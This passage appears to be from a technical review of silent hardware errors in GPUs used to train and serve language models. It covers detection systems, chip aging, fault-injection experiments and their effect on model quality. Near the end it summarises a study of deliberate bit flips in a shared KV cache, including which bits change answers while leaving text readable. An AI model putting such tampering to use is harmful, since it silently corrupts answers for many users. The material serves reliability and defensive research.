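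The paper also gives an error rate of 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> for one faulty GPU, which is easy to misread as errors per run. The researchers ran the same matrix multiplication about 920,000 times. The correct value was about −8.6 × 10<sup>20</sup>, but the GPU sometimes returned nearly zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. If the rate were per run, they would have expected about 0.002 errors in total. They saw at least three, one for each kind of wrong value, which is more than one per 310,000 runs.

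The paper does not state the unit, but a rate per entry of the result would make sense. If the matrix had a million entries, 920,000 runs would produce 920 billion entries, of which about 1,800 would be wrong. The figure therefore can't be compared with the per-run error rates that Zheng and colleagues use, and it doesn't show how often a typical GPU fails.

The fault also depended on the input. When the researchers scaled the two matrices by different factors, errors appeared only in certain ranges of values.

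### How complete the count is

Eighteen incidents is a minimum. AEGIS checks matrix multiplication, attention and the operations that training recomputes, but not some lighter operations or parts of the model outside its main stack of layers. ByteDance knows of one fault that AEGIS missed for this reason. Engineers found the faulty GPU by other means, which included investigating crashes and NaNs and periodically repeating whole training tasks. *OpGuard*, a paper about another ByteDance debugging system, mentions silent errors that existing checks had missed, though those checks may or may not have included AEGIS.

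Sampling probably reduces the number of errors AEGIS detects more than the number of faulty GPUs it finds. Suppose it checks one operation in ten, and a defective GPU makes 20 errors that a check would recognize. AEGIS would miss about 18 of them but have an 88% chance of catching at least one. A GPU that makes only one such error would go undetected nine times out of ten. Since the incidents came from just 13 GPUs, the count is a better guide to how many machines were faulty than to how many calculations went wrong.

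Some of the statistical warnings were hard to attribute to a fault. At the end of each step, AEGIS compares the checksum discrepancies of GPUs that perform the same operation on different data. It issues a warning if one is an extreme outlier, for instance a million times larger than the 90th percentile. Of 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults. Six came from a single GPU over a month, and offline tests never reproduced the problem. Three occurred early in training, when unusual numbers are common, and may have been false alarms.

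As at Poolside, a software bug also set off an alarm. It had written data to the wrong place in memory.

All these figures come from one company, and the paper doesn't name the type of GPU. Alibaba's rates for ordinary processors differed by a factor of more than 100 between designs, so another chip could easily have a very different rate.

AEGIS found 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, as ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs. If each half covered 17.5 million GPU-hours, the interval between incidents grew from 1.3 million GPU-hours to 3.5 million, or from about six days to 15 on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. The decline is not certain, because a split this uneven would happen by chance about one time in ten even if the rate were constant. But we would expect a decline if a small number of defective chips cause most of the errors. A company that starts checking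 an existing cluster might find errors more often than every eight days at first and less often later, unless more of its chips become defective with use.

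## ByteDance's 23 defective GPUs and the evidence on chip aging

Zheng and colleagues argue that GPUs do become defective with use. They studied 23 GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters that had made silent errors. Ten had failed offline tests that ran real training workloads, and the other 13 had disrupted live training jobs. The researchers also built SDCHUNTER, a system that finds a defective GPU by repeating part of a training run.

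### When the faults appeared

The table shows when ByteDance first detected silent errors on its defective GPUs. The last column assumes that "around one year" means months 7 to 12.

| First detection | Share of GPUs | Share per month |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 25% | n/a |
| First two months | 25% | 12.5% |
| Months 3 to 6 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Around one year | 40% | about 7% |

These shares describe a small sample, but it isn't clear exactly how many GPUs it includes. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of GPUs if the total is 40, which is how many ByteDance had confirmed when it submitted the paper. But 23 GPUs, split into groups of 6, 6, 2 and 9, would give nearly the same percentages.

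Zheng and colleagues conclude that damage builds up over a GPU's life, and that once a GPU starts making errors, it typically makes them more and more often. The vendor attributes this to electrical stress from intensive computation, which gradually changes the circuits' resistance. However, readers can't check these claims, because the paper gives no resistance measurements and doesn't show any single GPU's error rate rising over time.

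The dates show when ByteDance noticed a fault, which may be long after it began, so they are weaker evidence than they look. A GPU could be defective from its first day and go unnoticed for a year. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, report that Google's defective AI accelerators had a median of about one wrong result per 1,100 hours of checked computation. Google checked only 1% of the running time in those training jobs, so it would take about 12 years on average to detect a wrong result from a typical defective chip.

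Old defects alone don't easily explain the late rise in ByteDance's figures, though. If every GPU had been defective from the start and ByteDance had checked equally well throughout, it would have found the most error-prone GPUs first, and detections would have become steadily rarer. Instead, they fell and then rose again. If the sample is 40 GPUs, ByteDance found four in months 3 to 6 and 16 in the following six months. At a constant rate over those ten months, finding four or fewer in the first four would happen by chance about one time in 20.

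So something probably changed, but it may have been how defects were detected rather than the GPUs themselves. A new model with different operations, or a first round of tests with real workloads, could have exposed many old defects at once.

### How transistors and wires wear

A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its gate exceeds a threshold. Two processes raise this threshold over the years. In bias temperature instability, the voltage on the gate traps charges in the thin insulating layer next to it. In the other process, charges called "hot carriers" gain so much energy while the transistor switches that some enter the insulation. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* that transistors partly recover from bias temperature instability when the voltage goes away, but not from hot-carrier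 damage.

*Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted*, an industry primer, describes how wires also wear out through electromigration, in which the current pushes metal atoms along a microscopic wire until gaps form and the wire breaks. Electromigration would fit the vendor's explanation, because a wire that is losing metal has a higher resistance, but ByteDance's paper doesn't name a specific mechanism.

A higher threshold makes a transistor slower. Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, use this approximation:

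delay ∝ 1 / (μ × (V<sub>dd</sub> − V<sub>th</sub>))

Here V<sub>dd</sub> is the supply voltage, V<sub>th</sub> is the threshold voltage, and μ measures how easily charges move through the transistor. Suppose the supply voltage is 0.8 volts and the threshold is 0.3. According to Sarmadi and colleagues, the threshold rises by about 0.05 volts over about ten years. The difference V<sub>dd</sub> − V<sub>th</sub> then shrinks from 0.5 to 0.45 volts, and the delay grows by 11%.

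If the chip lowers its supply voltage to 0.6 to save power, the same shift lengthens the delay by 20%. An aged chip can therefore work correctly at one voltage but start making errors within hours of switching to a lower one.

A slow circuit produces wrong bits because the chip's clock ticks at fixed intervals, and at each tick the storage circuits record whatever values have arrived. A simple adder, for example, passes carries from right to left. To add 7 and 1, or 0111 + 0001 in binary, it has to pass a carry all the way to the leftmost digit. If the clock ticks just before the last carry arrives, the chip records 0000 (0) instead of 1000 (8). The same adder gets 4 + 1 right because 0100 + 0001 needs no carry. Real adders use shortcuts, but some inputs still take longer than others, so a worn circuit may fail only on certain numbers.

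Designers leave a safety margin for this slowdown. In the AI accelerator that Xie and colleagues simulated, the slowest path took 1.542 nanoseconds and the clock period was 1.6 nanoseconds, a margin of less than 4%. To keep the chip fast enough for ten years, its control system had to raise the supply voltage in small steps from 0.90 to 1.02 volts. But a higher voltage also speeds up aging. The threshold voltage of one of the two types of transistor rose by 105 millivolts, compared with 73 millivolts at a constant supply of 0.90 volts.

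Xie and colleagues propose raising the voltage less often and accepting some errors. In their test case, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, they allowed accuracy to fall by up to 0.5%. For six of the nine types of calculation they examined, the voltage never had to rise, and the chip used 14% less power on average. A chip that followed this policy would make silent errors by design as it aged, so two chips in normal working order could disagree.

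The effects can be much larger if the margin is too small. Sarmadi and colleagues simulated an image classifier at 0.6 volts and found that aging caused a 50% drop in accuracy even when the transistors were under stress only 20% of the time. However, both studies simulate 14-nanometer circuits, and neither measures how many real chips become defective with age.

### Ordinary wear or hidden defects

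Google's engineers blame manufacturing rather than aging. Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 chips per million have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, at least ten times the industry's target. About 1,000 per million can cause silent errors. Some of these chips start to fail only after they enter service, but usually well before the end of their expected lifetime, so the researchers don't think end-of-life aging is the cause. ByteDance's GPUs failed within about a year, so the same argument applies to them.

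Google also detected most defects late on one of its server platforms, where a few days of testing before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines. At ByteDance the share was 25%, while Alibaba found about 90% of its defective processors before they entered service. These differences probably come from the tests as well as the chips. Semiconductor Engineering (2026) describes ITHICA, a method from Stanford and Google that adds extra error checks to test programs. In a trial on more than 3,000 servers, the extra checks found 39% more defective servers than the programs' own checks did on the same machines.

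Only a small share of Alibaba's detections came late, even though some of its processors had been in service since 2017, which suggests that aging has a limited effect on ordinary processors. The ten defective processors whose ages Wang and colleagues list were between six months and three years old. But ordinary servers may run under lighter loads than GPUs that train models around the clock.

Some chips clearly do get worse after they leave the factory. Google returned a small, hand-picked fraction of its defective chips to their vendors for analysis, with these results:

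- 36% showed no fault that the vendor could reproduce.
- 29% failed a vendor test that they had passed before.
- 28% had a defect that the vendor's tests had not covered.
- 7% suffered damage on the way to the vendor's test environment.

So about half of the chips whose faults the vendor could explain had changed since their original tests. Mitra and colleagues call these early-life failures and still count them as manufacturing defects. A defect can be present from the start but cause a fault only later. For example, a wire that was made too thin carries the same current through less metal, so electromigration might break it within a year, while its neighbors last for ten.

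I think the most plausible reading of ByteDance's data is also that use makes some GPUs worse, but mainly those that already had a weak spot.

If healthy chips are wearing out, failures should keep climbing in the second and third years, whereas if weak spots are to blame, failures should become rarer once the weak chips are gone. ByteDance's chart of first detections covers only about 350 days, which is too short to distinguish between the two explanations.

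Other sources mention aging without measuring it. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022), a paper from Meta, lists age among the factors that bring out silent errors. On Computer Architecture Today, Gizopoulos names aging as one of three causes, along with factory defects and timing differences between chips, but says their contributions vary. A company could get better evidence by running the same recorded training steps on every GPU at installation and again a year later.

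### What triggers the errors

The first wrong result that ByteDance detected on each of the 23 GPUs came from one of nine kinds of operation. It came from ordinary matrix multiplication on four GPUs, attention on three, and a step specific to mixture-of-experts models on another four. These models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or "experts". The remaining 12 GPUs first failed in six other kinds of operation, such as averaging.

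Whether a fault appears can also depend on the number format. Zheng and colleagues tested four GPUs that got matrix multiplications wrong. Three failed with 32-bit numbers and three with 64-bit numbers, but all four gave correct results in bfloat16 and the other 16-bit format. All four would have passed a stress test that used only bfloat16. The researchers suspect that high-precision circuits fail more often because they are larger and more complex. Four GPUs are too few to confirm this, and AEGIS did find a GPU that failed at bfloat16 multiplication.

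In another experiment, the researchers varied the size of the input numbers on three GPUs. Two of them made errors in 32-bit calculations across the whole range, and the third made them only within certain bands. The third GPU's errors were smaller than 0.001, so they could easily disappear in later calculations. One of the other two was off by thousands. It also got every 64-bit result wrong and took 50 times as long as a healthy GPU to compute them.

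A fault may not appear every time, even with an operation and numbers that can trigger it. For each GPU, the researchers repeated the workload that had raised the alarm and counted how often it gave a wrong result. The rates ranged from 100% to 10<sup>−6</sup>%, or one in 100 million. At one second each, 100 million repeats would take more than three years, so the lowest rates presumably come from very short calculations.

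This irregularity makes a hardware fault look like a software bug. In one case, a GPU made an error while recording which tokens should go to which expert. The program crashed a few steps later because two lists had different lengths, and the error message pointed to a correct line of code.

In another case, engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint. The prediction error jumped in the first two runs but not in the next two. It jumped again in at least four of the remaining six, but at different steps from before. A software bug would usually cause a jump at the same step each time, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware and eventually found a defective GPU.

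### Why standard tests miss defective GPUs

Zheng and colleagues compared several existing methods on ByteDance's confirmed cases. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these whole numbers if the total was 40 GPUs:

| Method | Defective GPUs detected |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's diagnostic tool | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| GPU-Burn, a stress test that keeps multiplying matrices | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Search for inputs that are likely to expose a fault | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
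| Monitoring the prediction error and gradient size | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Checking the training algorithm's internal records against calculated limits | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Monitoring logs for abnormal behavior | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |

The first three are offline tests, and each missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. In *How-To Detect Silent Data Corruption in Distributed Training Jobs*, Kambli similarly warns customers of the cloud company Crusoe that a GPU may pass NVIDIA's standard diagnostic and still corrupt data.

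SDCHUNTER scored 100% in this comparison, but ByteDance used SDCHUNTER to find the 40 GPUs, so a defective GPU that it missed would probably not be on the list. Its score of 91% on artificial faults is more informative, although artificial faults may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

The hardware's own sensors gave no warning either. Temperature limits, clock frequency, performance counters and error registers all looked the same on defective and healthy GPUs, and the number of errors that ECC reported was unrelated to the silent errors. (The GPU that took 50 times as long on 64-bit calculations is an exception of sorts, since a simple speed test would have exposed it.)

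Closer monitoring can hide a fault. When the researchers added code to record intermediate results in detail, two defective GPUs made fewer errors. The extra code changes the timing and order of operations inside the chip, which may remove the conditions that trigger the fault. An engineer who investigates a suspicious GPU this way might wrongly clear it. The added code also produced NaNs that had not appeared in the original run.

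Detailed monitoring is also slow. Computing a checksum after every operation added 684% to the running time, while computing one only when GPUs exchanged data added about 4%. The faster method can identify the faulty GPU but not the operation that went wrong.

### Replaying the run in two stages

SDCHUNTER therefore starts with light checks on the whole cluster and saves the detailed ones for a few suspicious machines. It repeats the original training steps, with the same model, checkpoint and text, because a simpler test might not trigger the fault.

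Suppose a cluster trains eight copies of the model, each spread over its own group of GPUs, A to H. Normally each group receives different text. When something looks wrong, SDCHUNTER goes back to the latest checkpoint and gives groups E to H the same text as groups A to D. A should then produce exactly the same numbers as E, B the same as F, and so on. SDCHUNTER compares short hashes of the numbers that each group passes from one stage of the model to the next.

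If the results from B and F differ, at least one of the two groups contains a defective GPU. SDCHUNTER then runs the same work on spare healthy machines, and a group whose results differ from theirs is the suspect. Training can resume without that group, usually within an hour of its isolation. This first stage repeats fewer than 100 training steps and slowed tests on 128 and 512 GPUs by less than 4%. Saving and comparing every intermediate result would have made those tests more than 1,000 times slower.

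In the second stage, which runs offline, SDCHUNTER replays the problematic step on the suspicious group and on a healthy one, and compares the intermediate results layer by layer. The first difference identifies the operation that went wrong and the GPU that performed it. Engineers then run the vendor's diagnostics on that GPU. If it passes, they replay the recorded work repeatedly until the error returns. ByteDance says it can find and confirm a defective GPU in under an hour, compared with several days before.

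It is less clear how the system finds the GPUs with the rarest errors. A fault that appears once in 100 million repeats is unlikely to return within 100 training steps, so the first stage could easily miss it.

### What reproducible training costs

This method works only if healthy GPUs agree, but numerical noise often makes them disagree in ordinary training. For example, a broken network card can cause the communication software to combine the gradients in a different order.

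Changing the number of GPUs has a particularly large effect on the results, because the training software then divides the work differently and chooses different versions of some operations. Zheng and colleagues ran the same training job on 64 healthy GPUs, on 64 GPUs that included a defective one, and on 128 healthy GPUs. The prediction error changed more when they doubled the number of healthy GPUs than when they introduced the defective one. An engineer who tries to reproduce a problem on a smaller cluster could therefore mistake this normal difference for a hardware fault, or overlook a real fault because of it. SDCHUNTER avoids the problem by changing only the number of copies of the model it runs and keeping the way each copy is divided among its GPUs the same.

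ByteDance made its training bitwise reproducible with several changes:

- It fixed the order in which GPUs add numbers, and rewrote some operations to make this possible.
- It turned off automatic tuning, which can select a different version of an operation from one run to the next.
- It locked the method and order that GPUs use to exchange data, even if network conditions change.
- It saved the starting points of its random number generators, so that random choices come out the same in a replay.

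These settings stay on during normal training, since a replay has to match the original run. They changed the time per training step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%, partly because reproducible runs also make software bugs easier to find. The first figure doesn't include the work of rewriting the operations, and another company's software might slow down more. Still, it suggests that speed is not a strong reason to avoid reproducible training. (Deployed models pose a different problem, because the mix of users' requests keeps changing.)

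By the time ByteDance submitted the paper, SDCHUNTER had handled 40 incidents. Some of the GPUs involved may also be among the 13 that AEGIS found, since ByteDance uses the two systems together. The paper doesn't give the total GPU-hours needed to calculate a failure rate from these incidents.

SDCHUNTER also starts a replay only after a visible symptom appears, and large errors don't always produce one. In one experiment, the researchers changed 10% of the values inside a model by either 1% or 10% during training. At first the prediction error differed from an undisturbed run's by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

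## Amazon's experiments with faulty machines in model training

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues trained models on 15 machines with real faults, whereas the ByteDance researchers added artificial errors to a healthy training run. Three of the four authors work for Amazon's cloud business. Each machine held several AI chips and had failed a cloud provider's routine tests by making silent errors. Some began to fail these tests only after a period of training, which fits ByteDance's evidence that some chips get worse with use.

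### Isolating a single error

The researchers paired each faulty machine with a healthy one and trained the same model on both, using the same text. The software kept the order of every calculation the same, so healthy machines produced identical results, bit for bit, and any difference had to come from the fault.

However, errors carry over. If a machine gets one number wrong in the first layer, almost every later result will differ too, even if the machine makes no further mistakes. The researchers therefore corrected the faulty machine at different intervals:

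- **One operation:** They compared the machines' results after each attention or feed-forward block (the two main parts of a layer) and overwrote the faulty machine's results with the healthy ones.
- **One training step:** They let the faulty machine compute a whole gradient and update its weights, then replaced those weights with the healthy machine's.
- **A whole training period:** They corrected nothing and let the errors accumulate.

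The frequent copying slowed the machines down, which seems to have hidden some errors. Machine 14 made errors only in rare bursts when the researchers corrected every operation, but its gradient was wrong at every step when they corrected only the weights. The error counts for single operations are therefore probably too low.

### From wrong values to different weights

The machines' error rates on single operations varied widely. Machine 11 got 2.9% of the values in its forward attention results wrong, and machine 10 got 0.5% wrong. Every other machine got fewer than two in 100,000 wrong, and three made no errors in this test. Some errors were very large. At machine 9's worst moment, its wrong attention values were off by an average of 119 times the correct value.

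Ma and colleagues also tried the row-sum check on matrix products, using 32-bit numbers. It raised frequent alarms only on machine 14. They suggest that on the other machines the errors were too small for the check to detect, that the check itself lowered the load on the chips, or that the faults lay outside matrix multiplication.

The first explanation is plausible because Amazon's tolerance allowed for the worst possible rounding. For two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of similar random numbers, an entry would have to be off by roughly 90 times the size of a typical entry to be detected. AEGIS adapts its tolerance to the discrepancies it observes, which are far smaller than the worst case, so its better results don't contradict Amazon's.

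Within a training step, the errors mostly shrank to a small change in the gradient. The researchers measured the length of the difference between the faulty and correct gradients as a percentage of the correct gradient's length. The largest difference at any step on any machine was 5.1%. If the correct gradient for two weights were (3, 4), with a length of 5, an error of this size could change it to (3, 4.255). In a large cluster, averaging with gradients from healthy machines would dilute the error further.

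The researchers trained a model with about 8 billion weights for 2,500 steps on each machine. Throughout training, the prediction errors on faulty and healthy machines were nearly identical, but the weights moved steadily apart. On machine 13, the weights matched the healthy machine's exactly until about step 450 and then quickly drifted away.

Most of the models drifted at similar speeds, even though some machines made errors millions of times as often as others. This suggests that an error only starts the divergence and training then amplifies it. Numerical noise could probably start the same process between two healthy machines, so a difference in weights is not by itself a sign of damage.

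### Ninety fine-tuned models

To look for damage, the researchers fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral 7B, on each machine. (Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task.) They used six sets of multiple-choice questions, which makes 90 runs on faulty machines. The results fall into three groups:

| Result compared with the healthy machine | Runs |
|---|---|
| Exactly the same answers | 28 |
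| Some different answers, with similar accuracy | 60 |
| No correct answers | 2 |

Both ruined models were trained on machine 6. In one of these runs, the prediction error jumped shortly before the end of training, and the model had no time to recover. Two other machines had similar jumps earlier in training on the same task, and their models ended with normal accuracy. Random guessing would get some multiple-choice questions right, so a score of zero suggests that the ruined models no longer gave usable answers.

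Machine 6 had seemed fairly harmless in the earlier tests. It got only about two in a billion forward attention values wrong, and its gradient was never off by more than 0.4%. Machine 11 made far more errors but produced six normal models. A machine's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it will do.

The 60 models in the middle group scored between 2.8 percentage points below and 4.1 points above the healthy machine's model. On one set of math questions, training on faulty machines changed 32% to 42% of the answers but hardly changed the accuracy. Training on a healthy machine with the examples in a different random order changed more of the answers, 57%.

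Ma and colleagues conclude that silent errors change no more answers than a different random order does, but their results on a set of science questions are an exception. The different order changed 14.6% of those answers, while six faulty machines changed more, up to 21.5%. They compared the machines with only one alternative order, so it's hard to know whether this gap is meaningful.

### Unstable training makes errors worse

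In a follow-up study, Amazon researchers used 12 faulty machines to test which kinds of training suffer most. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, and β<sub>2</sub>, which controls how long the size of past gradients affects later steps. High values of either can make training unstable. They counted a result as clearly worse if the final prediction error was more than 0.5% above the healthy machine's.

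| Training setup | Machines with clearly worse results | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.0005, β<sub>2</sub> 0.95 | 0 of 12 | 0.17% higher error |
| Learning rate 0.001, β<sub>2</sub> 0.95 | 0 of 12 | 0.32% higher error |
| Learning rate 0.005, β<sub>2</sub> 0.95 | 5 of 12 | Training diverged |
| Learning rate 0.0005, β<sub>2</sub> 0.999 | 6 of 12 | 3.08% higher error |

The learning rate of 0.005 gave the best model of the four on a healthy machine. A developer who tunes training for the best result could therefore choose a setting that is especially vulnerable to faulty hardware.

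The damage also depends on where training is in the "loss landscape", a map on which each place is a possible combination of weights and its height is the prediction error. A small change to the weights changes the error only slightly on gentle ground, but can change it a great deal near a cliff. Training usually starts on steep ground. When the researchers trained on a healthy machine for the first 2,000 steps before moving to the faulty machines, the learning rate of 0.005 caused no clear damage.

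Training that is stable on a healthy machine can still go wrong on a faulty one. In another setup, training on the healthy machine showed no large jumps after step 3,000, but five of the 12 faulty machines finished with clearly worse results when they continued from the same point.

Model size also mattered. One machine made no errors with the standard model but produced NaNs with a model whose layers were almost three times as wide. Skipping the steps with NaNs didn't help, because the gradients kept growing and training diverged. Limiting the size of each gradient value reduced the damage in other runs but couldn't prevent these NaNs. The tightest limit also made the model trained on the healthy machine about 2% worse.

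### Thousands of runs with artificial defects

Real faulty machines are scarce, and researchers can't choose when they fail. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) therefore simulated defects in NVIDIA's H100 GPU, recorded the resulting wrong values, and inserted similar errors into the training of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They completed 7,664 training runs, each simulating one defective GPU among 16.

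They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between. In 57% to 76% of runs, the final perplexity was within 1% of the fault-free value. Fault-free runs also varied by up to 1%, so they could not tell these models from fault-free ones by perplexity. The table shows the results for the smaller of their two models, in three number formats.

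| Number format | Within 1% | Changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16-bit) | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 (16-bit) | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Most of the failed runs crashed, so an operator would have noticed them. The 8-bit format had the most crashes but almost no hidden damage.

These percentages depend on the error rates the researchers chose to test, so they are not the odds for a real defective GPU. When the GPU made an error in at most one step in 100, the effect on perplexity was indistinguishable from normal variation. Damage appeared at error rates of one step in 20 and above. When the GPU made an error at every step in FP16, the median perplexity was 28.58, almost the same as the fault-free 28.54, but the worst 5% of runs ended above 192.

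Defects that appeared earlier in training did more harm. Tyagi and colleagues attribute this to the model's instability early on, but an earlier defect also has more time to cause errors. Amazon's comparison is better evidence for their explanation because its runs spent a similar number of steps on faulty machines, 4,000 for those that continued from step 2,000 and 5,000 for those that started from scratch.

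Tyagi and colleagues also tested some of the larger models on reading and on identifying what pronouns refer to. Even models with nearly normal perplexity scored lower than fault-free ones. Amazon's experiment with a different random order shows why such a drop needs careful comparison with the ordinary variation between healthy runs.

### Errors that fade and errors that last

Xia and colleagues tested transient faults in different parts of a model. For each part, they measured the largest rise in prediction error during training and the rise that remained at the end. The faults that caused the largest rises often did no lasting damage.

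Attention shows why. It takes a weighted average of tokens' "values", with weights that come from comparing each token's "query" with other tokens' "keys". Suppose two values are 10 and 20 and their weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so their average is 13. If an error in a query swaps the weights, the average becomes 17, which looks plausible even though the model has given the larger weight to the wrong token. If an error instead changes the first value from 10 to 10,000, the average becomes 7,006, which is easy to spot.

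In the experiments, errors in values caused large jumps in the prediction error that faded as the model rescaled its numbers and made further correct updates. Errors in queries and keys caused small jumps but left the largest differences at the end. A company that watches only for jumps could therefore miss the errors with the largest lasting effects.

Xia and colleagues' protection system calculates queries and keys twice and checks for sudden changes in the size of other results. It also multiplies all gradients by 32,768 before the backward pass and divides them by the same number afterwards, which makes some bit flips less harmful. For example, in a gradient of about one millionth, a certain bit is normally 0, and flipping it makes the number 65,536 times larger. After the multiplication, that bit is already 1, so flipping it makes the number 65,536 times smaller, and losing a tiny gradient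 does much less harm than inflating it.

They tested the system on a model with about a billion weights, with ten wrong values per fault. The finished model's most likely next token matched the fault-free model's 94.2% of the time without protection and 99.1% of the time with it. Training took 1.65% longer with protection. On a second model, the system slowed training by 6.76%.

### Repeating a suspicious step

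In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits inside the GPU's matrix multiplications. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the final prediction error. Errors in the backward pass did much more harm than those in the forward pass, because they directly corrupt the gradient.

They also found a problem with gradient clipping, a common safeguard that scales down the gradient if its length exceeds a limit. If one enormous error makes the length infinite, the software divides the gradient by infinity and every value becomes zero. In a large cluster, this could discard the work of thousands of healthy GPUs in that step. The algorithm would then update the weights using only stored information from earlier gradients.

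Their detection method checks for sudden changes in the size of the weight updates and repeats the training step when it finds one. Lower numbers in the table are better.

| Model size | No faults | Faults | Faults, with suspicious steps repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The check slowed training by about 1% or less. Without it, each fault set training back about 30 to 40 steps. But the researchers turned off the faults while repeating a step, and a real defective GPU might make another error during the repeat. They also used a single GPU, so they didn't test how errors spread through a cluster.

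### How realistic the artificial errors are

In the gate-level simulation by Tung and colleagues, many results became zero. Among the values with flipped bits, fewer than 40% had just one flipped bit. Flips were least common in the exponent, where Altenbernd and colleagues injected their faults, so a typical wrong value from a real defect may do less harm than the ones in their experiments.

But a real defect can corrupt many values at once. Faults in the circuits that schedule work often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one GPU processing unit, and the wrong values tended to appear at regular intervals. The LLM-PRISM experiments were more realistic because they copied such patterns from simulated hardware, though they still gave single-bit flips more weight than flips of several bits.

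### Is training robust to silent errors?

Training should absorb many silent errors, because averaging dilutes one GPU's mistake, the model repeatedly rescales its internal numbers, and later updates can undo some of the damage. The experiments mostly support this for occasional errors. Altenbernd and colleagues saw no effect on the final prediction error when they injected faults into one training step in 1,000. Google confirmed a lower rate in its Gemini 2.5 run, about 1.5 corrupted steps per 10,000, although the true rate may be higher.

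Averaging protects against some errors better than others. In the LLM-PRISM runs, errors in the gradients for the weights did little harm, while errors in the forward pass did much more. A forward error can spread through all the later layers and distort most of a GPU's gradient before averaging.

A model with a normal average prediction error could also still predict badly in rare situations. Suppose 0.1% of the test text is about some specialized subject. The probability the model gives each correct word in that text could fall by a factor of about 20,000 before the overall perplexity rose by 1%. There is no obvious reason for random hardware errors to concentrate their damage in this way, but a normal average doesn't rule it out.

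Model size is another source of uncertainty. The models in the three fault-injection studies had between 60 million and 1.3 billion weights, and even Amazon's had only about 8 billion. Meta used 32,000 GPUs to train a model with about two trillion weights. A larger cluster can average a faulty gradient with more healthy ones, but Amazon's follow-up suggests that larger models can trigger faults that smaller ones don't.

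These studies measured prediction error, differences in weights, agreement between models and scores on ordinary language tests. None measured whether errors during training affect safety-relevant behavior, such as refusing dangerous requests. The closest evidence comes from *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), in which Rubey, Coalson and colleagues flipped bits in finished models and saw harmful actions become more common in one model but not in two others.

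Amazon's method could fill this gap. Researchers could train a model to refuse dangerous requests on each faulty machine, then compare its refusals with those of several models trained on healthy machines with the training data in different random orders. They would need the healthy models to tell hardware damage from the ordinary differences between training runs.

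## Experiments on wrong bits in a deployed model

When a deployed model answers a question, no other chips average out a hardware error and no later training step undoes it. The operator usually has no correct answer to compare with the output, so they can't monitor prediction error. The hardware error either disappears within the calculation or changes the text the user reads. Many users share some stored results, so a single wrong value can affect thousands of answers.

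### A stored result that many requests share

The keys and values that attention uses for earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so serving software stores them in a KV cache in GPU memory instead of recomputing them at every step.

Many requests begin with the same text. A company's support chatbot, for instance, might put the same instructions (a system prompt) before every customer's question. vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, computes the keys and values for this shared text once, in blocks of 16 tokens, and every request reads the same copy. vLLM doesn't check whether a block has changed since it was computed.

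Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, flipped single bits in these shared blocks and counted how many answers went wrong. They were studying deliberate attacks, but a flipped bit has the same effect on the model whatever caused it. They ran Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, on requests that shared their first 96 tokens. At each of 30 random places in the stored values, they flipped one bit and sent the same requests again. When they repeated the requests without a flip, the answers were always identical, so every difference came from the flip.

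### What one bit does to a number

The model stored its numbers in bfloat16. One of the 16 bits gives the sign, eight form the exponent, and seven hold the digits. Engineers number the bits from right to left, starting at 0. The table shows what happens to 0.75, which the format stores as 1.5 × 2<sup>−1</sup>.

| Flipped bit | Sign, exponent, digits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
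| Lowest digit (bit 0) | 0 01111110 1000001 | 0.754 |
| Highest digit (bit 6) | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| Sign (bit 15) | 1 01111110 1000000 | −0.75 |
| Highest exponent bit (bit 14) | 0 11111110 1000000 | 2.6 × 10<sup>38</sup> |

A number like the last one dominates a weighted average. Flipping bit 14 made the answers incoherent at two of the three places Yamamoto and Matsuura tried, which users would soon notice. They therefore concentrated on bit 6 and the sign bit, because flipping either one left the text readable. The two bits gave nearly the same results, so the figures below are for bit 6 only.

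### Changed answers and wrong answers

The percentages in this table cover only questions that the model answered correctly without a flip.

| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short Python programs | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions, with reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia questions | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

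The model always picked the highest-scoring token, so an answer could change only where a flip reversed the order of the top two. This mostly happened where their scores were almost equal. A long answer has many such places, but the choice is often unimportant, for example between two names for a variable in a program. A trivia answer is only a few words long, so it rarely changed, but a change usually made it wrong. (The scoring was a little strict, since it rejected "Tamar River" where the expected answer was "Tamar". By the researchers' own reading, 47% of the changed trivia answers were really wrong.)

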